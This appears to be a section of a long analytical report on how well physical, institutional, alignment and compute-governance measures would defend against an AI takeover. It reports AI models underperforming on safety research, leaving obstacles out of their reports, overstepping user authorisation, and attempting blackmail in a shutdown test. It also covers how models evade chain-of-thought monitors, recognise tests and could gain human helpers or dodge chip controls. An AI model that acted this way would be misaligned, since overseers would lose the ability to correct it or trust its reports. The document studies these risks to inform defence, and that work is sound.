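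Caps on robots work much better against extermination, because the AI's human helpers would die with everyone else. While a cap held, the AI would still need people, unless it found another way to become self-sufficient, such as the tiny self-copying machines that Cotra considers possible. Having fewer capable robots would also make a shutdown easier. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a research lab for robot safety, warn that stopping a large fleet might mean visiting many warehouses, hospitals and homes. Keeping every robot online so that its maker could stop it remotely would create a security risk.

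### Keeping workers, and counting on them to refuse

Governments could preserve skills by requiring people to stay in maintenance jobs even where machines could replace them. Alt and colleagues note that when a process is automated, people lose the practical understanding they need to run or even control it. Companies then redesign the workplace around machines, as they already have in warehouses and ports, which makes the change hard to reverse. Workers who could still run a power station by hand would make any AI shutdown less disruptive, regardless of whom the AI had recruited.

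But workers do not provide supervision just by being present. One of Lee's readers imagined a rogue AI in control of an Amazon warehouse. It could send anything anywhere, because the staff pick and pack items as the system directs, and they would not know they were helping it. Keeping people in these jobs is therefore a partly dependent measure. Their skills remain useful, but their supervision may be worth very little.

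Refusal requires more of workers, who would have to notice the trouble, stop work together, and hold out longer than the AI could manage without them. Lee made the best case for refusal in the same exchange. Lee described an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers that wanted to build an army. It would need factory permits, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The people building the weapons would work out what they were making, and some would report it. On a deserted island, the AI would first have to build ports and airports, and governments would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops might produce small arms, but not the heavy equipment needed to win a world war.

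Readers replied that an AI could hire or blackmail people remotely. That could get many small jobs done, but it does not explain how an AI could secretly build an army. Lee's argument seems right about new weapons factories. It is much less reassuring if the AI gains influence over a government that already has an army, because nobody would have to build anything and the orders would look normal.

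Soldiers can still refuse orders, and Alt and colleagues call their support the last check on a coup. They also point out that automating an army cuts the number of people who have to agree from thousands to a few at the top. Refusal as a safeguard depends partly on AI's lack of robots and industry. It works best against strange, conspicuous projects and worst against routine work, and it weakens as machines take over the jobs.

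### Cutting off supplies

An AI also needs electricity, fuel, spare parts and new chips, and governments could withhold any of these. The effects would come at very different speeds. A power cut works at once unless there are generators, and the generators need fuel. A ban on new chips could take years to starve an AI of computing power, because the chips it already had would go on working. (Limiting chips to slow AI development in the first place is a different policy.)

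Cutting off an AI's supplies works only if every important supplier complies. The AI could buy through front companies or from a country that ignored the ban, but it would have to keep those suppliers cooperating for as long as the ban lasted, which is harder than smuggling out one copy of itself. The measure still works only while AI needs people to supply it, and it harms everyone else, because homes and hospitals use the same grid and fuel.

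### What these measures are still worth

Failing the test doesn't make a measure useless. The table separates what each one offers against extermination from what it offers against control.

| Measure | Class | Worth against extermination | Worth against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off data centres | Dependent | High, if officials act before copies spread | High while the AI runs on known hardware and has no allies in key posts, low afterwards |
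| RAND's global options | Dependent | A last resort that could itself kill many people | Low, and the damage would make people less able to respond |
| Limits on robots | Dependent | High for as long as they hold worldwide | Low, apart from making a later shutdown easier |
| Keeping people in maintenance jobs | Partly dependent | Moderate, because the AI goes on needing those people | Moderate, because society can run without the AI |
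| Workers refusing | Partly dependent | Moderate, because somebody may expose the preparations | Moderate against visible projects, low against hidden rule |
| Cutting off supplies | Dependent | Moderate, if the AI still lacks its own industry | Low to moderate, depending on how many suppliers comply |

Measures that keep an AI dependent on people help most against extermination, but that dependence also gives a misaligned AI a reason to control the people it needs. A cap on robots could make mass killing less likely and still leave companies and ministries open to capture by an AI.

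Cotra also expects a period when nobody will be sure whether the few people still working in AI's supply chain are irreplaceable. A cautious AI might hold back then, since a mistake would be fatal to it. People who relied on its caution would also be gambling on whether those workers are irreplaceable.

Exposure is the benefit that carries over best to control, because when an AI has to act through people, any one of them could report it to the authorities. This helps only if worried people know where to go and expect somebody to listen. Wasil and colleagues describe a scenario in which some employees see the danger but do not know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. As remedies, they propose that a government agency regularly interview staff at the leading AI companies and that specialists trained to recognise an AI emergency answer a hotline. Both measures are cheap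 compared with a ban on robots.

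## Do alignment and interpretability research work against every route?

Alignment research tries to change what an AI wants to do, while power cuts and limits on robots make it harder for the AI to act. An AI that does not want lasting control over people has no reason to recruit helpers, capture a ministry or threaten a government with a pathogen, even if many people are willing to help. If developers could reliably build such systems, the arrival date of capable robots would matter much less.

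In principle, alignment therefore works against every route. Developers choose the AI's aims, train the model towards them and check that they hold in real use. None of these steps depends on the AI being unable to act physically, and giving it human helpers would not change its aims. In practice, each step is difficult, and developers have trouble knowing whether they have succeeded.

### When an attempt would look worthwhile

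The philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists the conditions an AI must meet before it would rationally try to take over. It must be able to make and carry out long plans, and takeover must be among the plans it considers. It must care about outcomes in the world far enough ahead for a takeover to succeed and pay off. It must also judge that trying is better than its best peaceful alternative. That comparison has five parts, and alignment and outside defences affect different ones.

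| What the AI weighs | What alignment can change | What outside defences can change |
|---|---|---|
| How much it values having control | Give it aims that control would not serve | Little, though dependence on workers makes a world without people worth less to it |
| How much it dislikes the steps needed | Make it unwilling to deceive or harm people even when that would work | Little |
| How good its peaceful alternative is | Make it content with the work people give it | Some, since people decide what a cooperative AI may have |
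| How bad a failed attempt would be | Make it care about the damage | Make shutdown or retraining likelier after a failure |
| How likely success is | Nothing directly | A great deal, by guarding weapons, computers and offices |

A simplified calculation shows how these parts interact. Suppose an AI values success at 100, failure at 0 and peaceful work at 60. Trying is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 60%. If training makes it dislike the necessary deception so much that success is worth only 70, the threshold rises to about 86%. If success is still worth 100 but failure is worth −40, because people would retrain it, the threshold is about 71%. Outside defences can then push the chance of success below the threshold.

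Carlsmith's main criticism of older arguments about AI risk is that they assume an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. If that were true, alignment would have to be nearly perfect. For example, if an AI valued a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0, a 99% chance of success would make trying worthwhile even if it valued peaceful work at 98. With a 50% chance, valuing peaceful work at 51 would be enough to deter it. Similarly, people do not fully share each other's values, but few attempt a coup, because most coups would fail and most people have something to lose.

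An AI trained never to lie might still find a plan in which it says nothing false and a human helper lies, so developers also need to instil fewer kinds of reluctance if fewer routes are open. Physical dependence leaves open the routes through people and institutions, where an AI's reluctance to deceive and manipulate matters most.

Carlsmith assumes that the AI weighs its plans sensibly and judges its chances fairly well, so his framework does not cover a reckless system like ChaosGPT, which might attempt something hopeless. He also points out that an AI might at first want only slightly more freedom, computing power or assurance of staying switched on, and later find that taking control would serve its aims. Alignment therefore has to address these small oversteps as well.

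Another approach is to build AI that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world rather than act to change it. One part would generate theories that account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions and give a probability for each answer. To keep it from using its predictions to steer events, its makers could have it answer as if it did not exist. It could also estimate how likely another AI's proposed action was to cause harm, and block the action if the risk was too high.

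Scientist AI is still a research plan. Even if it worked, companies would want agents, which can run a business or finish a software project. A Scientist AI would then be an extra check on those agents, and somebody would have to insist on using it.

### Systems and people that alignment does not cover

Alignment protects people only from the systems it is applied to. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the July breach of Hugging Face. A takeover needs only one capable system that its developers trained badly or had not finished training.

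Bengio and colleagues explain why developers' good intentions are not enough. Developers may state a goal in a way that allows unintended readings. They see no way to write down the difference between right and wrong conduct without listing every case. Even if a goal is stated perfectly, a model may learn a slightly different one that produces the same behaviour in training but different behaviour later. A model might also take control of the mechanism that scores it and give itself high scores. It would then have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown to keep receiving them.

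Bengio and colleagues expect that some operators would knowingly release a self-preserving AI for profit, out of malice, or because they want AI to replace humanity. An aligned AI elsewhere might help people resist such a system, but it would not stop that system just by behaving well itself.

An obedient AI can also help someone do harm. Developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, resists attempts to talk it out of its rules much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Refusals protect less when people can download a model and retrain it. A head of government who wanted to stay in power illegally could give an AI a series of orders that each looked lawful. These cases need defences that work no matter who gives the orders, including the measures against biological attack covered in a later section.

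### Repairing the failures that researchers can measure

The best recent evidence that alignment work can speed up comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The paper covers ten kinds of bad behaviour that have public tests, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards).

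For each failure, five AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method and spent about 30 minutes using it to train a small open model on one chip. A separate evaluator then scored the method by the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that it had closed. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five tests, and that mean falls to zero if any test shows no improvement. They never saw the test questions. The evaluator also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

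On all ten failures, the agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model on an extra test they hadn't been told about. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

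That comparison favors the agents, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while each figure for the agents is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues see the result as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing the tests and improving what the agents find. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while they paid their human researchers $150 an hour.

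The repairs were also partial. When Chen and colleagues tested which parts of their set-up mattered, the full version closed between 23% and 29% of the gap on sycophancy. In a further experiment, closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

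A weaker model can therefore help align a stronger one, at least on failures that people have described and can test for. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive long further training on other tasks, and they warn that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Takeover is an even harder problem, because tests would find no bad behavior in a model that behaves well until it could win.

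### When AI does the alignment research

Chen and colleagues picked tasks that a fixed test can score, but much of alignment research has no such test. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) set aside the dangers that a scheming model sabotages the research and that nobody finds a solution. Even then, they argue, AI agents doing this research could produce convincing work with a critical mistake that neither people nor other AI agents notice. The developers would then train the next model and wrongly believe they had aligned it.

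Sabotage may not be safe to set aside either. A monitor in the study by Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score. Ten agents built training data that imitated the tests, and eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some did more than one of these. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. They say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

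More worryingly, OpenAI found that when GPT-6 Astra worked on safety research, it added unnecessary preparatory steps, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused (thezvi, *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*). OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, some framed as safety research and others as work on making AI more capable. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria under the safety framing and about 16% under the capability framing. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed no such gap.

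The model's motive is unclear. Marcus Williams, one of the OpenAI researchers, thinks it may find these tasks suspicious but avoid refusing openly. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits his explanation, since safety research often involves asking for bad behaviour in order to study it. Nate Soares, who thinks nobody should build superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, saw the finding as a sign that developers do not understand what is happening inside their models and should back off.

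Whichever reading is right, safety work slows down relative to everything else. In most sessions, OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour. A model that quietly weakened this research could also help produce a misaligned successor. Once an AI's aims are good, they stay good whoever its helpers are, but making them good depends on a company. Developers who let AI do work they cannot check are already partway along the route through institutions.

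### Reading what a model does not write

If good behaviour can be misleading, researchers would like to look at the computation behind it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a way of doing this at Anthropic. A language model passes each piece of text through a series of layers, and at every layer its state is a long list of numbers, *h*. The method, called the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in *h* would change the final layer, both at that point and later in the text. It then averages the estimates over a thousand sample texts:

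*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*

The model's current state is multiplied by *J*, and the result is turned into words the way the model does it. This produces a ranked list of words that the state makes the model more likely to use at some point, even if it never uses them.

The list reflects part of how the model reaches its answers. When Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appears in the internal list before it answers 8. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with "ant", and the answer changed to 6.

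Gurnee and colleagues then used the lens on a well-known test of blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant and reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens listed "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers suppressed the patterns for words like "fake" and "fictional" and ran the test again. The model then said it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0.

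So part of the model's clean record came from recognising the test, although in most of the altered runs it still refused on ethical grounds. Zero attempts in 180 runs is also limited evidence, because it is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7%, which would mean a great many attempts by a system running in millions of copies.

The lens also picked up aims that developers had planted. One model's trainers had taught it to give answers that suited a set of biases in the software that scored them, and to hide that it was doing so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its internal list even for a multiplication question. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the planted aim, and an older reading technique missed both.

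But the researchers knew what had been planted, and so which words to look for. Nobody would have that advantage with an aim that arose by accident. The lens finds only concepts that fit in a single unit of the model's vocabulary, and Anthropic estimates that the part of the network the lens reads accounts for less than a tenth of internal activity. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that all misaligned reasoning passes through that part. A bad habit the model had practised often enough might run automatically, much as the model continues a Spanish text fluently without using that part.

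Outsiders can at least check the method, since Anthropic has published code for it and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Researchers can also use the findings in training. Gurnee and colleagues trained a smaller Claude model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted its work and asked it to reflect. The model behaved better even when nobody interrupted, and suppressing the new internal patterns largely undid the improvement.

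### Written reasoning is becoming less useful

Many monitors take a simpler approach and read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes for itself while working on a problem. A monitor can catch a harmful plan if the model writes it there. OpenAI's overview reports that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor in this way. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating details.

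When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without getting caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that it had asked for this behaviour, and it found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. Still, the second trend makes the first harder to believe, because fewer flags can mean that a model misbehaves less or that it leaves less for the monitor to find. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, adds that Astra is remarkably good at recognising tests and might behave well to pass them.

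Newer model designs may make the problem worse. Astra uses a looped architecture, which runs its internal state through the same layers repeatedly so it can do more work before writing anything down. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead the industry towards a common standard for readable reasoning.

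OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models besides reading their chain of thought. The Jacobian lens is one candidate, but the main evidence for it comes from Claude models, and it has not yet been shown to be useful on a looped design like Astra's.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes three kinds of evidence that the company combines. OpenAI runs fixed tests for known risks, monitors models during training and real use, and has auditors try to provoke bad behaviour. It acknowledges that each has gaps. For example, models may recognise the fixed tests. Combining them helps only if their blind spots differ, and a model that can tell when people are watching could defeat several at once.

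### Somebody has to act on a warning

Alignment, if it works, removes the danger, while interpretability only reveals it. An interpretability finding protects people only if it is correct, reaches someone with the authority to stop the system, and convinces that person. An AI without robots could still interfere after the finding is made, by winning over the executives who receive the report or by helping a colleague explain it away. Interpretability is therefore a partly dependent measure. Its methods work equally well on an AI with many helpers, but a few helpers in the right company could make its findings useless.

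In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of warning signs in internal tests, Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking back. This is the smaller kind of overstep that Carlsmith thinks could come before a takeover attempt, though the model had not tried to take over anything.

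Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains why the fault was hard to avoid. The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to train an agent to push through obstacles and still stay within its limits. Customers pay for that persistence, so developers have a commercial reason to accept some overstepping. OpenAI accepted a delay instead, which is evidence that alignment tests can change a company's decision. But the behaviour was visible in ordinary tests, and the company was already under heavy scrutiny. If a profitable model behaved perfectly, a faint warning sign in its internals would be much easier to dismiss.

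Shelving a release also protects the public more than it protects the developer. A model has to run inside the company before anyone can test it, and a takeover through a company could begin there. OpenAI has kept the underlying model for further training, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Engadget also quotes an earlier report in which OpenAI said the industry had not "solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

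GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to the system card that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He argues that equal scores from a model that recognises more tests mean that developers are losing ground. The inference is reasonable, but the scores alone cannot prove it. OpenAI released this model after strengthening its monitoring and some other safeguards.

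Company executives made both decisions, so the value of a warning depends heavily on who else receives it. In September OpenAI published a voluntary scheme for disclosing misalignment, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. Such disclosure lets outside researchers and officials question a company's judgement, so an AI would need to do more than persuade a few executives to ignore a problem. But OpenAI decides what to report, and an AI that had won over the company's leadership could influence that choice too.

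## Does compute governance still work if an AI has human helpers?

Developers mostly control alignment work, but compute governance gives outsiders some influence over AI development. It means monitoring or limiting the chips and data centres needed to build AI, which governments can do without the developers' agreement.

Compute governance also relies on AI's physical dependence on people, in this case to make its chips. A small group of helpers could not run the long supply chain behind an advanced chip, but they could divert chips that other people have made. So whether compute governance still works depends on how many chips the AI needs and how easily its helpers could get that many.

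### Why chips are easier to control than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for compute governance. Developers build AI from data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can copy published data and algorithms at almost no cost, and deleting the original leaves the copies in place. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict an encryption method called RSA.

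Chips are physical objects, and four properties make them easier to govern. Officials can detect them, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips that draw a great deal of power. Only about 140 data centres in the world were of the size used to train GPT-4 in 2023. Officials can also count chips and measure how fast each one works. Owners can deny others access to them, since two people cannot use the same computing capacity at once and whoever holds a chip can disconnect other users. Very few firms supply them. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design above 90%.

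Governments could use these properties to make cloud companies report large training runs, or to keep an international register of chips. They could also require several parties to approve a risky training run.

Sastry and colleagues argue that governments must regulate how developers build AI as well as how people use it. Running one copy of a model takes so little hardware that investigators may not know which computers to check after a model is stolen. Limits are therefore much stronger when they apply before a dangerous system exists than after.

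### The test applied to each limit

Until a dangerous system exists, no AI is recruiting helpers. People who evade compute limits do so for their own reasons, mostly money or national advantage, so the limits need willing governments and companies. But nobody can be sure when the first dangerous system has appeared. A model that a company already runs internally could argue against limits on its successor, and the executives would have commercial reasons to agree. AI's ability to recruit helpers therefore has little effect on early limits at first, but can weaken them as AI systems gain influence.

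| Limit | Who has to cooperate | How an AI's helpers could defeat it | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Governments, chip makers and resellers | Buy or rent chips through front companies | Partly dependent |
| Reporting thresholds | Developers and cloud companies | Misreport a training run or split it up | Partly dependent |
| Chip location checks | Chip makers and data-centre owners | Run the AI on a properly registered chip | Partly dependent |
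| Agreed pacing | Rival governments and companies, for years | Persuade one side's leaders to withdraw | Partly dependent |
| Finding an escaped AI's chips | Cloud companies and police in many countries | Rent the chips in their own names | Dependent |
| Cutting those chips off | Whoever holds them | Refuse, or move a copy elsewhere | Dependent |

### What two years of progress do to a threshold

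A reporting rule needs a threshold to determine which models it covers. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) counts as a possible systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the serious risks, and report serious incidents. From August 2026, the Commission can enforce these duties by demanding documents, testing the model, fining the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or having the model withdrawn from the European market.

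The difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If a capability needs *C* operations today and efficiency improves *g*-fold each year, then after *t* years it needs

*C* / *g*^*t*

With a 3-fold yearly gain, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. With a 6-fold gain, it would need about 2.8 × 10^24. A rule that applied only above 10^26 would miss the capability in both cases. The European threshold of 10^25 would stop covering it after about 25 months with the 3-fold gain and about 15 months with the 6-fold gain.

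Nobody knows the true rate of progress well. It depends on which ability researchers measure and on whether they count improvements made after the main training. The leading companies also publish less about their methods than they used to, so outsiders must infer much of the gain. Errors compound each year, so a regulator who assumed 3-fold annual progress when the truth was 6-fold would be wrong by a factor of two after one year and eight after three.

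Regulators could lower the threshold every year, but they would soon collect reports from universities and small firms with harmless models. Sastry and colleagues advise leaving small-scale computing alone and reviewing the controls periodically. Regulators could also use the threshold only to decide which models to test, and base any further duties on the results. The European law leaves some room for this, since the Commission can change the threshold or designate a model that falls below it.

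Even a fixed threshold is useful, because the biggest developers also benefit from efficiency gains and will probably be the first to reach a new dangerous ability, with a training run well above the threshold. The authorities would then have some time to prepare before smaller developers could copy the result, though in the example above that time is shorter if progress is faster. This reasoning fails for specialised models, such as some used in biology, which may be dangerous without needing much computation.

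### Export controls up to December 2026

The United States has the most developed chip controls, although it designed them mainly to stay ahead of China. The Biden administration began requiring licences for sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In December 2025 Donald Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, now two generations behind Nvidia's best, to approved Chinese customers.

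Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions for these sales, which include a limit of half the number sold to American customers for domestic use and testing by an outside laboratory in the United States. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from that generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them and did not explain why. About 600,000 H200s were then in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China, because Beijing wants its companies to use Chinese processors.

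Controls also depend on the officials who run them, and those officials can speed up approvals without any AI persuading them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the US export-control agency, pressed staff to approve these sales faster.

Until November, Chinese companies could also rent remote access to advanced chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that this supplied 24% of China's AI computing power (Mint, *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*). Since 19 November, a US rule has required a licence to supply or use chips for remote access above a certain amount. Data centres already renting out more than that have 90 days to get a licence (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim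 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is a qualifying American company.

The rule sets its limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

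Efficiency gains would erode this limit too. With 16-bit numbers, 12 million units is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. A customer who rented exactly that much and ran it at full speed would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, but less than six months for 1.1 × 10^25 and about six weeks for 2.8 × 10^24. Real training runs are slower, perhaps by a factor of two or three. Even so, hardware that falls far short today could be enough in two years.

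The rule may also be legally weak. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the same agency used to tell companies that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules. The agency had also backed a bill to widen its powers, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The new rule also deletes an earlier control on model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. The government had never enforced that control, but deleting it still matters because someone who steals the weights doesn't need the chips used to train them.

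### What smugglers show about an AI's helpers

Prosecutors allege that people have got round these controls by smuggling chips. The Department of Justice (2026) reports charges against 17 defendants in six investigations, involving chips worth billions of dollars. It is also investigating Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. La República's *Nvidia endurece los controles sobre sus chips en el extranjero* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* estimate that Megaspeed sent about $12 billion worth of processors to China between March 2024 and June 2025. Megaspeed says it obeys the law.

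Officials spotted suspicious activity and opened an inquiry in 2024, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Yet a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for another eight months, according to a *New York Times* report described in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia has argued that it had the Commerce Department's permission to supply Megaspeed.

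If the allegations are right, a cloud company, a subsidiary and a third country were enough to move a huge number of chips, and the people involved needed only ordinary commercial motives. An AI with money could use the same channels without its suppliers knowing who the customer was. Its purchases could also be harder to notice, because the smugglers' customers wanted enough chips to train large models, and an AI that only wanted to keep a few copies running could buy far fewer.

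Checking where chips are would make smuggling harder. Nvidia now requires specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips. It covers just over 100,000 chips so far, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, about a sixth of the number of H200s held in Hong Kong.

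A location check can show that a chip is in the right building, but not whose work it is doing. An AI that rents time in a lawful data centre would pass. The November rule adds checks on customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must keep records of how data centres check who owns or controls their customers, and that a data centre's failure to answer counts as a warning sign. These checks are designed to detect Chinese ownership, so a human helper with a clean record and a local company would pass them.

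### Agreeing to go slower

Governments could also count chips to verify an agreement on the pace of AI development. The parties would have to agree on a limit, count one another's chips and data centres, and keep to the limit even when one of them thought it was falling behind. Counting chips helps most with verification, which matters because rivals have little reason to trust promises they cannot check.

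So far the two leading countries have agreed on much less. In September Trump and Xi Jinping set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. When the two leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, officials still had to settle how the channel would work, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. At the meeting, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump rejected "globalist regulation" of it.

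The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this ("SI", short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI). None of these agreements limits computing power. If an AI escaped, though, one government could use the incident channel to ask the other to shut down copies on its territory.

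Export controls work against an agreement to slow AI development. Bessent described America's technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government that thinks this way will not readily slow down. Controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which Bessent thinks is probably many years behind. If it catches up, far more firms will be able to make advanced chips, and governments will lose much of the advantage of having so few suppliers.

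### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a restraint that does not need an agreement. It is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one state rushes to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, its rivals have a reason to stop it. The state could lose control of the system, which would endanger every country, or keep control and dominate its rivals. The rivals could start with covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs and, if those fail, perhaps strike data centres. Since every state can foresee this, none should dare to make an all-out attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues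 believe the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and let other states see what the centres are for.

Unlike every other limit discussed here, this proposal would leave an AI facing foreign governments it had not persuaded, even if it had won over its developer's executives and its own government. To get around the limit, it would need helpers in several rival governments at once.

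The threat is much less certain to work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a training run for a dangerous system may look like any other, and efficiency gains will make such runs smaller. AI also improves gradually, so a state could approach superintelligence without taking a step that clearly justified an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list setting escalation thresholds and watching rival projects among the "wicked" problems, which have no clean technical solution.

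Carrying out the threat is also dangerous. Bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start a war, and a rival that expects its enemies to hold back for that reason may not be deterred. A covert cyberattack is less risky, but may only delay a project whose engineers have kept copies of their work. Christiano's worry about confusion also applies here. An AI that wanted two governments to fight could make an ordinary project look like a bid for dominance, or an accident look like sabotage.

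Sabotage would also come too late if the system had already escaped, since there would be no single project left to attack. According to VOA, Wang himself wrote in November that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, and he urged researchers to leave the "default path".

### Finding an AI that has already escaped

Officials trying to cut off an escaped AI face the same obstacles as in an emergency shutdown, and much depends on who holds the chips. Sastry and colleagues think that chip owners can easily expel a hacker once they detect the intrusion, and that monitoring energy and computing use could reveal it. This is reassuring if an AI breaks into a data centre by itself.

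Compute governance works much less well if the chips' owner is on the AI's side, whether willingly or because someone has deceived them. The owner controls who can use the chips and would keep out the authorities, who would need a court order or a foreign government's help for each such owner. If the chips were smuggled, there might be no accurate record of where they are.

Chip controls would still limit how much the AI could do. People who fear a huge workforce of AI copies assume the copies would have the same chips that trained the model. Copies hiding on a few hundred rented chips would be a far smaller workforce, and the AI would need many more chips to match a large company's output. Getting and running those chips would involve large purchases and heavy electricity use, which investigators can look for even when they cannot find the first copy. Limits on large concentrations of chips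 are therefore worth keeping after an escape, provided governments set them up beforehand and still control the people who enforce them.

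## Can governments and companies be made hard for an AI to capture?

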